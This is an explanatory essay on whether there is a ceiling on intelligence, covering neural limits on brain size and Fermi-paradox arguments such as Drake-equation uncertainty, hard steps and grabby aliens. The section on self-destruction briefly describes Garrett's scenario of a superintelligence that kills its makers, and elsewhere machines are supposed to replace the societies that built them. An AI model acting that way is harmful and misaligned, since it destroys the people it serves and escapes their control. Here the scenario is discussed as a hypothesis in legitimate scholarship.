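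A neuron's cell body also has a minimum size. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* found in simulations that compartments less than 5 micrometres wide produced more than ten false spikes a second. These compartments also seemed too small for the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy.

### How large a useful brain could be

Several researchers have combined limits like these to estimate the best size for a brain. Cochrane and colleagues put it at about twice the volume of ours, and estimated that our brains process information 20% to 30% below the optimum. The best brain would then process information only 25% to 43% better than ours. In 1984, John Prothero and John Sundsten modeled the folds of the cortex. Axons enter and leave each fold through a neck at its base, and in the model the total area of these necks is greatest in a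 brain of 2,800 cm³.

Hofman's estimate is about 3,500 cm³, or two to three times the present size. It comes from measurements of monkeys, apes and humans, which show how grey matter (mostly cell bodies and local connections) and white matter grow with the brain. The volume left for all other parts, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, is:

$$S(V) = V - aV^{0.985} - bV^{1.241}$$

- V is the volume of the whole brain.
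- aV^0.985 is the volume of the grey matter of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain.
- bV^1.241 is the volume of its white matter, which grows faster than the brain as a whole because the exponent is greater than 1.
- a and b are constants that fit the curves to the measurements.

In Hofman's model, the subcortical parts of the brain reach their greatest volume when the whole brain measures 3,575 cm³. In larger brains they shrink as white matter takes up more of the space, and at about 8,750 cm³ no room is left for them. Hofman argues that a brain larger than 3,575 cm³ would become worse at combining information, and he treats that size as the peak of processing power.

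The exact figure depends heavily on the exponent for white matter, which Hofman gives with a margin of 0.02 either way. If white matter still made up 22% of a 100 cm³ brain, the maximum would be about 5,400 cm³ with an exponent of 1.22 and about 2,500 cm³ with 1.26. The maximum is also based on the room left for certain parts of the brain, and it isn't obvious that thinking would get worse as soon as this room began to shrink, since the cortex would still be growing.

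The calculation by Cochrane and colleagues has other weaknesses. They assume that the brain produces 50 watts of heat, over three times Hofman's figure, and that insulated axons fill 90% of it. They also repeat the myth that we use less than 10% of our mental capacity. More importantly, they define intelligence by how much memory a brain can compare with its current situation in a given time, and deliberately ignore how well it chooses what to compare. A chess program that examines a million sensible moves can beat one that examines a billion random ones. A brain could presumably also improve by using its neurons better.

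All three estimates make the risky assumption that larger brains would follow the design of existing ones. A biologist who knew only rodents, for example, might have calculated that 86 billion neurons required a 36 kg brain and concluded that human intelligence was impossible. Primates avoided this problem because their neurons stayed small. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

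### Which limits come from neurons

A brain grown in a tank, with as much blood and space as it needed, would not be limited by a birth canal, a skull or a shortage of food. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that heat would matter only in a brain at least ten times as wide as ours. Blood vessels would take up a larger share of the brain as it grew, but it could double in width three times before they filled about half of it.

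The brain in the tank would still have noisy ion channels, slow axons and delays at its synapses, because these limits come from neurons themselves, not the body. But they mostly limit how quickly information can move and how tightly neurons can pack, and a slower brain might still solve harder problems. A signal takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to cross our brains. In a brain ten times as wide, it might take 100 to 200 milliseconds, which would be dangerous for an animal escaping a predator but would hardly matter to a mathematician with a month to find a proof.

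Neurons also create the need for wiring, but the amount depends on the brain's design. A very large brain could consist of several human-sized brains with relatively few links between them. About 200 million axons join the two halves of a human brain. Two whole brains connected like that could exchange information far faster than two people talking, and people already solve problems together that none of them could solve alone. Nobody knows how to grow such a brain or make it work, but the possibility suggests that neurons could do more than a single tightly connected brain of the best size can.

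Fox offers another reason to think that brains are near their limit. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth observed that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and the memory of events. These distant lineages may have arrived at the same design because there is little room to improve it. But animals have faced these tasks for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done algebra for a few thousand at most, so the argument is much weaker for abstract reasoning.

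Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He told Fox that a "law of diminishing returns" was more likely, with each further investment in the brain bringing less benefit. Hartley's news story, *Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution*, has a much bolder headline, but quotes Laughlin as saying that brains have both grown and shrunk during evolution because the best balance changes with circumstances.

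The evidence supports a biological ceiling on how fast and compact a brain can be, and our axons are probably no more than a few times the minimum width. It doesn't support a ceiling on intelligence just above the best human minds. Even Hofman, who writes that we have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", puts the peak at a brain more than twice the size of ours, and the most intelligent people have brains of roughly ordinary size. Computers face different constraints, partly because they can expand by adding hardware while a brain has to fit inside a skull, as *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* notes.

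## How the absence of aliens is used to argue for an upper bound

The silence argument holds that minds far above the human level are impossible, because otherwise some older species would have produced them, and we would see them spreading or see what they had built. If the argument works, it also applies to minds not made of neurons, which limits on neurons do not cover, because a civilization with millions of years could presumably have built machines more intelligent than itself if such machines were possible. The argument assumes that many species arose before ours and lasted long enough to reach the highest possible level of intelligence. It also assumes that a species able to raise its intelligence, or to build machines more intelligent than itself, will do so.

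The argument that older species exist and have had plenty of time comes from astronomy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. If one star in a billion had given rise to an intelligent species, there would have been 250 such species in our galaxy. Most of them would have had a long head start on us. Ćirković's *Permanence* quotes an estimate that the average Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 6.4 billion years old, about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. A billion years ago, life on Earth was mostly microbes. But "one in a billion" is only an illustration, and the true fraction could be so small that we are alone.

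### The assumption that intelligence will rise

The silence argument assumes that species will raise their intelligence if they can, though people who use it seldom mention this. The argument fails without that premise. If species usually stayed at whatever level they happened to reach, we could have many neighbours no cleverer than ourselves in a universe that allowed far greater minds. Natural selection often leaves a trait well below its limit, so the premise has to be about species that raise their intelligence on purpose.

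The historian of science Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, named this premise the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that knowledge brings a competitive advantage, so a society that turns down the chance to become more intelligent risks losing out to a rival or to machines.

Dick uses the principle to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the silence argument. He estimates that the first intelligent species in our galaxy could have appeared four or five billion years ago, and thinks that intelligent machines almost certainly take over from living beings within about a thousand years of the first computers. A civilization that lasted a billion years would then be biological for only a millionth of its history. If so, most of the intelligence in the universe is artificial and far beyond ours. Dick suggests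 that we hear nothing because such machines would have little interest in signaling to beings like us, though they might listen to our signals. He agrees that intelligence rises wherever it can, but doubts that very intelligent minds would make themselves noticeable.

The evidence for the principle is thin. Dick admits that social scientists have no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and he extrapolates from trends on one planet. But the silence argument requires only that at least one civilization would raise its intelligence if it could. If a thousand civilizations had the chance and 999 refused, the last one could still have filled the galaxy.

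### Limits on science, technology and motive

Several writers have blamed the silence on a limit that every civilization eventually meets, though it is seldom a limit on intelligence itself. (Miles also expects aliens to be about as intelligent as we are, but he gets there from a theory of evolution.)

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described an "information barrier" in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the future of technology. Lem compared science to a communication channel between a civilization and nature, in which carrying more information takes more scientists. At the time, the number of scientists was doubling every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty, so it took eight times as many scientists to double the discoveries. If this continued, everyone on Earth would have to be a scientist within about fifty years. Lem expected the growth of science to level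 off some thirty to seventy years after he wrote.

Lem thought that a civilization at the barrier could respond in three ways. It could concentrate on a few fields of research, which might not include space travel. It could withdraw into an artificial world that outsiders would not notice. Or it could break through by building machines that surpass the human brain, or that gather knowledge from nature without any brain. Merely adding artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number couldn't grow forever either.

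Lem's barrier is thus a shortage of researchers, and superhuman machines are part of his solution. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) even describes them as the only option he left for continued progress. The barrier could explain the absence of aliens if nearly every civilization failed to overcome it, but that would not mean greater minds are impossible.

A Russian version comes closer to a limit on intelligence. Vladimir Khlumov suggested it in a short story in 1987, and the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov, in *On the Problem of the Super Reason in Astrophysics* (1997), developed it further. As Ćirković summarises the idea, intelligence can show itself only by working on the contents of the world. If a finite amount of information describes the whole world, then intelligence must be finite too. Lipunov's *Simple Universe* (1998) has a more dramatic version:

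1. Intelligent beings lose interest in whatever they have understood, and their intelligence withers without new phenomena to explain.
2. Humans took only two or three thousand years to reach quantum mechanics and general relativity, so the universe must be fairly simple.
3. Every civilization therefore discovers all the laws of nature within a few thousand years.
4. It then has nothing left to explain, and perishes.

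Lipunov treats the absence of advanced civilizations as evidence that this is what happens.

A civilization that knew the laws of nature would probably still have things to think about. People who know the rules of chess still have more to learn about the game, and in mathematics a few axioms lead to an unlimited number of theorems. Lipunov considers applying known laws a poor substitute for discovering new ones, but other minds may not share this taste, and a civilization bored with physics might still want to survive. Like Howey, Lipunov confuses how much there is to know with how able a mind can be.

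Lipunov does not conclude that intelligence has a ceiling. In *Tsiolkovskii's Paradox* he points to theories in which new universes keep forming. Intelligence would then have had endless opportunities to develop, so a superintelligence should have arisen somewhere. In *Scientifically discovered God* he identifies this superintelligence with God.

Ćirković's essay is mainly about Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), in which species keep their intelligence only while it helps them survive. Once a species has mastered its surroundings, its descendants do by instinct what their ancestors had to think about, and conscious thought disappears. One character compares the result to crocodiles, which only need to swim and eat. Intelligence would then settle below our own level, which would leave open how high it can rise before it declines. Ćirković objects that a civilization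 could protect itself with many layers of safeguards, each taking over when the previous one failed.

Antonio Gelis-Filho, a public policy researcher in Brazil, proposes a "universal limit to technological development" that stops every civilization short of colonizing its galaxy. Conor Feehly describes the proposal in Space.com's *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?* (2024). Gelis-Filho argues that new science requires ever more expensive experiments. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost $4.75 billion to build, and the ITER fusion project will cost an estimated $18 billion to $20 billion. Eventually the next experiment would need more energy than any existing technology could supply. Since physics is the same everywhere, every civilization would stop advancing when it reached the same kind of energy shortfall.

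Gelis-Filho adds an argument from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who studied why complex societies collapse. A growing society keeps adding specialists and infrastructure, but each addition tends to yield less than the one before, until a war or a drought can bring the society down. Gelis-Filho suggests that many alien societies collapsed in this way before they reached the limits of experiment.

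These are limits on technology, so a mind far above ours could exist and still be unable to leave its own solar system. Testing some final theory might take an accelerator the size of the Milky Way, but a rocket can be built without one, so it is also unclear why travelling to other stars should require new fundamental physics. Tainter's argument avoids this problem, because a society could collapse before it made full use of the physics it already had. But Dick points out that human civilization as a whole has survived for five thousand years while particular societies rose and fell.

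Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that advanced civilizations don't spread because they would gain too little from it. People's satisfaction with life seems to rise with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Vallstrom generalises this with a strict definition of diminishing returns. If f(x) is the benefit of having an amount x, then returns diminish when

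$$f(x) = O(x^{1/n}) \quad \text{for every } n$$

This means that, for every whole number n, the benefit eventually stays below some fixed multiple of the nth root of x. A logarithm meets this condition, but a square root grows too fast.

Suppose a civilization valued stars as people seem to value income. Going from one star to two would be worth as much as going from half the galaxy to all of it. The whole Milky Way would be worth only about 38 times as much as that first extra star, because it takes about 38 doublings to get from one star to the galaxy's 250 billion.

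Vallstrom thinks that superintelligent machines are probably feasible and would eventually replace the societies that built them. The explanation therefore limits what very intelligent minds would want, not how intelligent they could be. It also depends on those minds having tastes like ours. A mind that wanted as many happy lives as possible would value the billionth star as much as the first. Even a small benefit is worth having if getting it takes almost no resources.

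### How low the ceiling would have to be

Suppose that there really is a ceiling on intelligence. Whether it would keep the universe silent depends on how much intelligence a civilization needs to spread between the stars. Let C be the ceiling, H the human level, and S the level needed for spreading. The ceiling explains the silence only if it is below S, and it can't be below H, because we exist. So the explanation requires

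$$H \le C < S$$

If human intelligence is enough for spreading through space, a ceiling can't explain the absence of aliens, because it would have to be below the level humans have already reached. If spreading takes minds vastly superior to ours, the ceiling could also be far above us. The absence of aliens would point to a ceiling near the human level only if spreading took minds slightly better than ours.

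Armstrong and Sandberg tried to work out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They made two assumptions about future technology. One was that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. Since cells copy themselves and brains think, this allows for self-copying machines and artificial intelligence. The other was that people can automate any task that they can perform. Their plan goes as follows:

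1. An automated mine on Mercury, powered by one square kilometre of solar panels, launches material into space.
2. Factories turn the material into mirrors and solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to the mine. The mine speeds up as its power supply grows. If it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, the whole planet is gone in about 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.
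3. The collectors now surround the Sun in what astronomers call a Dyson swarm, and convert a third of its light into useful energy.
4. This energy powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at other galaxies.
5. On arrival, a probe slows down with a rocket and delivers a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material. The copies then spread through the new galaxy.

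Armstrong and Sandberg chose a replicator of 30 grams. For comparison, the smallest acorns weigh about one gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper bound was 500 tonnes, the weight of the replicator in a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The table shows their results for different kinds of braking rocket, with weights for a probe carrying the 30-gram replicator.

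| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Weight of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy, 30 g replicator | Time to collect the energy, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
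| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times cover launching probes to all the galaxies in each row, including spares in case some hit dust on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of the speed of light, where a speck of dust can destroy a probe. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the most distant galaxies.

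The two researchers then reversed the calculation to see how many galaxies could have sent probes to us. Probes travelling at half the speed of light that set out two billion years ago could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light and set out five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million. Any explanation for the absence of aliens therefore has to hold in millions of galaxies as well as our own.

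A civilization could also spread without all its members agreeing to it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that launching probes would take few enough resources for a small group, such as a religious movement or a persecuted minority, to do it alone. A government might send out its own probes first to stop anyone from escaping.

Hardly anything in the plan seems to require a mind above the human level. If people of roughly our ability could carry it out after centuries or millennia of accumulated work, a ceiling just above us would not explain the absence of aliens. A participant in an old online discussion made the same objection to people who saw that absence as evidence against dangerous superintelligent machines. The participant argued that the Fermi paradox would remain even if we knew for certain that superintelligence was impossible, because colonizers of any kind are hard to reconcile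 with our seeing no sign of them. Dick's account of the paradox supports this objection, since the physicist Frank Tipler, one of the paradox's best-known proponents, imagined self-copying machines only about as intelligent as humans.

### Whether human-level minds could do it

The main reply is that nobody has built any of this. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They admit it is much easier to show that physics allows a machine than to show that anyone could build it. They also think their estimates of dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable part of the design. With ten times as much large dust, it would be difficult to reach anything beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours.

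Rocket efficiency matters so much because a probe's weight grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{w}\right)$$

- m₀ is the weight of the probe before braking, and m₁ is the weight that remains afterwards.
- v is the speed it has to lose, and c is the speed of light.
- w is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a share of the speed of light, about 0.04 for the fission rocket.

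The fission rocket needs a starting weight of about 31 tonnes to stop 30 grams travelling at half the speed of light, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35 tonnes. If it turned only half as much of its fuel into energy, the starting weight would be about 9,600 tonnes. Collecting the energy for all the launches would then take about six days instead of half an hour, which is still very little time.

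Within our own galaxy, the rocket is much less of a problem because probes can travel more slowly. By the same formula, a fission rocket traveling at 1% of the speed of light could stop using fuel that weighs less than a third as much as its payload. At that speed, crossing the Milky Way would take about ten million years, which is short compared with the head start many civilizations would have had.

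The replicator is harder to defend. It would have to survive a journey of up to billions of years, land on an unfamiliar asteroid and build an industry without help. Designing a 30-gram machine that could do this may take more intelligence than humans have. In that case S would be above H, and a ceiling between the two could explain why we see no aliens.

But heavier machines would be easier to design. Freitas's probe needed only basic artificial intelligence and would take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a spaceship with human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe, though it would weigh thousands of tonnes and its crew might not get along. A ceiling near the human level explains the absence of aliens only if minds like ours could not make any of these designs work, even within our own galaxy and with a million years to try.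 We have no proof that they could, but our failure to do it in a century of rocketry is only weak evidence of such a limit.

Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a ceiling on technology. Perhaps no machine can keep working long enough to reach another star, or nobody can automate everything a replicator has to do. They know of no theoretical reason to expect such limits. But if the limits existed, they would stop a superintelligence as surely as us, and the absence of aliens would then be no evidence about how intelligent a mind can be.

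## How much the absence of aliens can tell us

The absence of aliens could be evidence that intelligence has a ceiling, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising their absence would be if intelligence had no ceiling.

### Updating on the silence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. You multiply the odds you gave a hypothesis beforehand by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

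How much the absence of aliens should raise the probability of a ceiling on intelligence depends on how likely that absence would be without one. Suppose someone starts by giving a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, to a ceiling too low for star travel. Under such a ceiling, nobody spreads between the stars, so we would certainly see no sign of anyone doing so. If seeing no sign is 50% likely without the ceiling, the odds double to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If it is only 1% likely, the odds rise a hundredfold to 100 to 19, or about 84%.

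A ceiling could also lie above the intelligence needed for star travel but below superintelligence. Species under that ceiling could spread just as superintelligent machines could, so we would expect to see the same sky as if there were no ceiling. The table adds this possibility to the example, with a starting probability of 15%.

| Hypothesis | Before looking | After, if silence was 50% likely without the low ceiling | After, if it was 1% likely |
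|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling too low for star travel | 5% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Ceiling above star travel but below superintelligence | 15% | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| No ceiling below superintelligence | 80% | 76.2% | 13.4% |

The last hypothesis stays a little over five times as likely as the one above it, however surprising the silence is. The silence could help us distinguish between the two only if superintelligent minds were much more inclined to spread than minds that were merely able to do so.

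### Why best guesses mislead

People who find the silence surprising often rely on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate the number N of detectable civilizations in our galaxy:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

People usually estimate the number of civilizations by making a best guess for each factor and multiplying the guesses. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed how badly this can go wrong, using an example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of a civilization at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 in 10^44. But when the researchers drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the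 time. A few draws with large factors produce most of the civilizations and pull up the average, while many other draws include a factor or two close to zero.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* gives a simpler case. God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be astonished to find none, since that happens half the time.

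Sandberg and his colleagues then gave each factor in the real equation a range. For every factor except the origin of life, they treated each tenfold step within the range as equally likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Earth-like planets in each such system | 0.1 to 1 |
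| f_l | Share of those planets on which life arises | Almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent species that we could detect | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The origin of life is by far the most uncertain. It might need an ocean or only a thin film of liquid near a hot spring, and nobody knows how rarely the right molecules come together. Sandberg and his colleagues centred their estimate on a generous rate of one origin of life per planet, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting average was 27 million civilizations per galaxy, yet the median was only 0.32. The researchers put the probability that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before taking the silence into account. They then worked out how much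 different observations should change these figures:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

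If we are alone, we will hear nothing, so silence is at least as likely as our being alone. If we take the 38% as the chance of silence without a low ceiling on intelligence, the 5% chance of a low ceiling in the earlier example rises to at most about 12%.

The silence also lowers the estimate most for whichever factor was most uncertain to begin with. In these calculations, it cut the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of up to 10^37, but at most halved the estimate of how long civilizations last. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that star travel is impossible. But they add that if f_c, the share of species that we could detect, were as uncertain as the origin of life, the silence could lower that estimate a great deal too. Someone who already had strong reasons to expect a low ceiling would therefore learn more from the silence.

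### Disputes over the estimate

The choice of ranges affects the result. One objection is that a range of 50 orders of magnitude settles the answer in advance. Sandberg replies in his FAQ, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, that the argument works even with other people's guesses. When the team combined published estimates of each factor at random, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was still 30%, but the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to about 10%. Using that 10% as the likelihood of silence would raise the 5% to 34%.

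In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) object that the calculation leaves out the one civilization we know of. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe were below 0.051, there would be less than a 5% chance of even one, so they reject those values. In their version of the model, this lowers the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, and in the galaxy from 48% to 32%.

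The change makes the silence only a little more surprising, because the nearest neighbours could still be billions of light-years away. The cut-off is also open to doubt, because somebody will be there to ask the question as long as one inhabited planet exists anywhere, and the whole universe may be vastly larger than the part we can see.

The fact that nobody settled the Earth before us is also hard to use as evidence, because settlers who arrived a billion years ago would probably have kept us from evolving. Two hypothetical galaxies show why this matters. Each has a hundred planets that could produce an intelligent species. In one, nobody can travel to another planet, and a hundred species evolve. In the other, the first species settles the remaining ninety-nine planets before anyone else can evolve there. Every species that evolves in either galaxy finds that nobody reached its planet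 first, so it can't tell from that alone which galaxy it lives in.

Some philosophers would still bet on the galaxy without travel, because it contains a hundred times as many species in our position. Their rule, the self-indication assumption, favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It would make our existence strong evidence for anything that keeps civilizations at home, including a low ceiling. Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) points out that the rule can lower the odds of reasonable hypotheses by factors of billions, more than any actual evidence could overcome.

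### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave one reason to expect intelligent aliens to be rare, based on humans having appeared fairly late in the time the Earth is habitable. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, and by current estimates it will stay habitable for only about another billion. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs to produce intelligent observers should match the lifetime of a star. If evolution usually needed much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it usually needs much more, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligent observers evolve.

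Carter blamed a few "hard steps", each of them, as he put it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), "against the odds within the allowed time". If a planet has to complete n such steps within a time T, its chance of success is roughly

$$P \propto T^n$$

With five steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to succeed. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps should be spread fairly evenly, with a similar gap left at the end. Five steps in 5.6 billion years would give gaps of about 930 million years, close to the time the Earth has left. The usual candidates for the steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These are about 840 million years apart on average.

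Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. People need at least half as much oxygen as today's air contains, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Humans may have evolved late because they could not have survived earlier.

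An event that seems to have happened only once may still have been easy. The descendants of other attempts could have died out, or the first success could have prevented a second. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the machinery of photosynthesis from bacteria only once, until they found that an amoeba had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if a similar group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of it. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

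If they are right, intelligent species should be more common than Carter thought. The silence would then be more surprising, and it would be stronger evidence for a low ceiling, but also for every other obstacle a species might meet after reaching our level. If hard steps are real, they can explain the silence without any limit on intelligence. Even if the last step, from apes to humans, was extremely unlikely, that would only mean evolution seldom gets this far.

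### Aliens that we cannot see yet

Robin Hanson, who named the Great Filter, has since suggested that expanding civilizations exist but that we can't see them yet. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilization "grabby" if it keeps expanding and visibly changes the space it controls. In their model, no other grabby civilization can arise within that space.

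The faster such a civilization expands, the less warning anyone gets. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first light takes a billion years to reach us, and its frontier arrives only about 110 million years later. At half the speed of light, we could watch it coming for a billion years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that fast expansion makes an empty sky unsurprising, because there is nothing to see before the light arrives and there may be nobody like us left to look after the frontier has passed.

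Hanson's team had a separate reason to think grabby civilizations exist. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the smallest stars can shine for trillions of years. If their planets are habitable, most of the chances for life to pass several hard steps lie in the future, and more than 99% of advanced species should appear after us. Our early arrival makes more sense if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent later species from appearing. The team estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, spread at more than half the speed of light, and could meet our descendants in 200 million to two billion years.

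All this depends on there being hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute, and on life being possible around small, dim stars. It also requires grabby civilizations to be so rare that only about one arises per million galaxies, so our galaxy must still be empty because they rarely get started. But if the model is even roughly correct, we should expect to see no sign of aliens even in a universe full of star travellers with no limit on their intelligence.

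*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion must be visible. If automated industry can spread without making a galaxy look different, then our failure to see aliens is even weaker evidence that none have expanded.

### Self-destruction and AI

Perhaps civilizations destroy themselves before they can spread. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is the usual cause. Every technological species develops it within a short time, while building self-sufficient colonies on other planets takes much longer. A war fought with AI weapons, or a superintelligence that regards its makers as a nuisance, could then kill everyone at once. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, Garrett gets

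$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

If civilizations last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable, there are just one or two in the galaxy at any time.

A superintelligence that had replaced its makers would still exist. Centauri Dreams objects that we should be able to see what such machines do, and Garrett himself writes that they would be especially well suited to exploring space. His filter works only if the machines perish too or never leave home. A nuclear war before superintelligence would avoid this problem, but then the filter would be war, which does not require AI.

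Any such explanation also has to apply to almost every civilization. If a hundred civilizations arose in our galaxy and each had a 90% chance of destroying itself, the chance that all of them did so would be about 1 in 38,000. If each had a 99% chance, the chance that all of them did so would be 37%. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, prefers explanations in which one cause affects many planets at once, such as a gamma-ray burst that wipes out complex life across a large part of the galaxy.

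Garrett's proposal is nearly the opposite of the silence argument. He assumes that machines can far surpass their makers, and uses this to explain why we see no aliens.

### Minds that stay quiet

The astrophysicist Mario Livio and the astronomer Martin Rees also think our failure to detect aliens is consistent with the existence of vastly intelligent machines. Writing in Scientific American, they suggest that organic brains may already be close to their limits, but that electronic computers have no such limits. Machines that design their successors need not inherit the drives towards aggression and expansion that natural selection favoured in living things. They could spend a billion years thinking quietly in deep space, where we would be unlikely to notice them.

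This would have to be true of nearly all machines. Hanson and colleagues point out that individual motives hardly matter over long periods, because the groups that do expand end up with most of the territory.

Sandberg and Ćirković have described a motive for lying dormant that might apply more widely. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is getting colder. A civilization that waited long enough could eventually get about 10^30 times as much computing from the same energy, so the most advanced minds might be asleep. They would still want to protect their fuel, though, and astronomers see stars burning it everywhere, with no sign that anyone is trying to stop it. Sandberg thinks it more likely that aliens do not exist or are very far away.

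*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) favours a more mundane explanation, in which technology has fairly modest limits everywhere and civilizations lose interest in exploring. Our failure to detect aliens is therefore compatible both with sleeping superintelligences and with civilizations only slightly more advanced than ours.

### What searches could still find

Astronomers have been looking for artificial signals since 1960, but they have searched very few of the possible places, frequencies and times. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that a civilization with our instruments could pick up our ordinary transmissions from about 59 light-years away, and our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Many scientists involved in the search are not puzzled that it has found nothing.

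Searches for alien signals do rule out some scenarios in which the galaxy has many civilizations. Under simplified assumptions and an optimistic view of how often civilizations arise, *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) finds that probably no more than about a thousand are broadcasting in the Milky Way. In *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, Grimaldi (2026) asked how many signals we would need to have missed since 1960 to have a good chance of detecting one now from within a few hundred light-years. The number was implausibly large, and could exceed the number of habitable planets in that region.

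Radio silence is poor evidence for a ceiling on intelligence near the human level, because species like ours send out radio waves. Such a ceiling alone would still allow a galaxy full of civilizations that broadcast but never travel to other stars. Finding many old civilizations of this kind would be good evidence that something stops nearly all civilizations soon after our stage, though it could be the difficulty of star travel rather than a limit on intelligence.

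Large structures are more relevant. The survey of 100,000 galaxies used in Sandberg's calculation looked for waste heat from civilizations that use most of their galaxy's starlight. It found none using more than 85%, but it could easily have missed one using 1%. Even in our solar system, nobody has searched thoroughly for small probes.

Finding life on Mars that had started independently would make the absence of aliens more surprising, because it would suggest that life begins easily. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel's *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) examined how such a discovery would change the estimated chance that a civilization spreads through space. Under two common starting assumptions, finding primitive life always lowered that estimate. The result is less straightforward if a universe where life starts easily is also one where civilizations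 tend to succeed.

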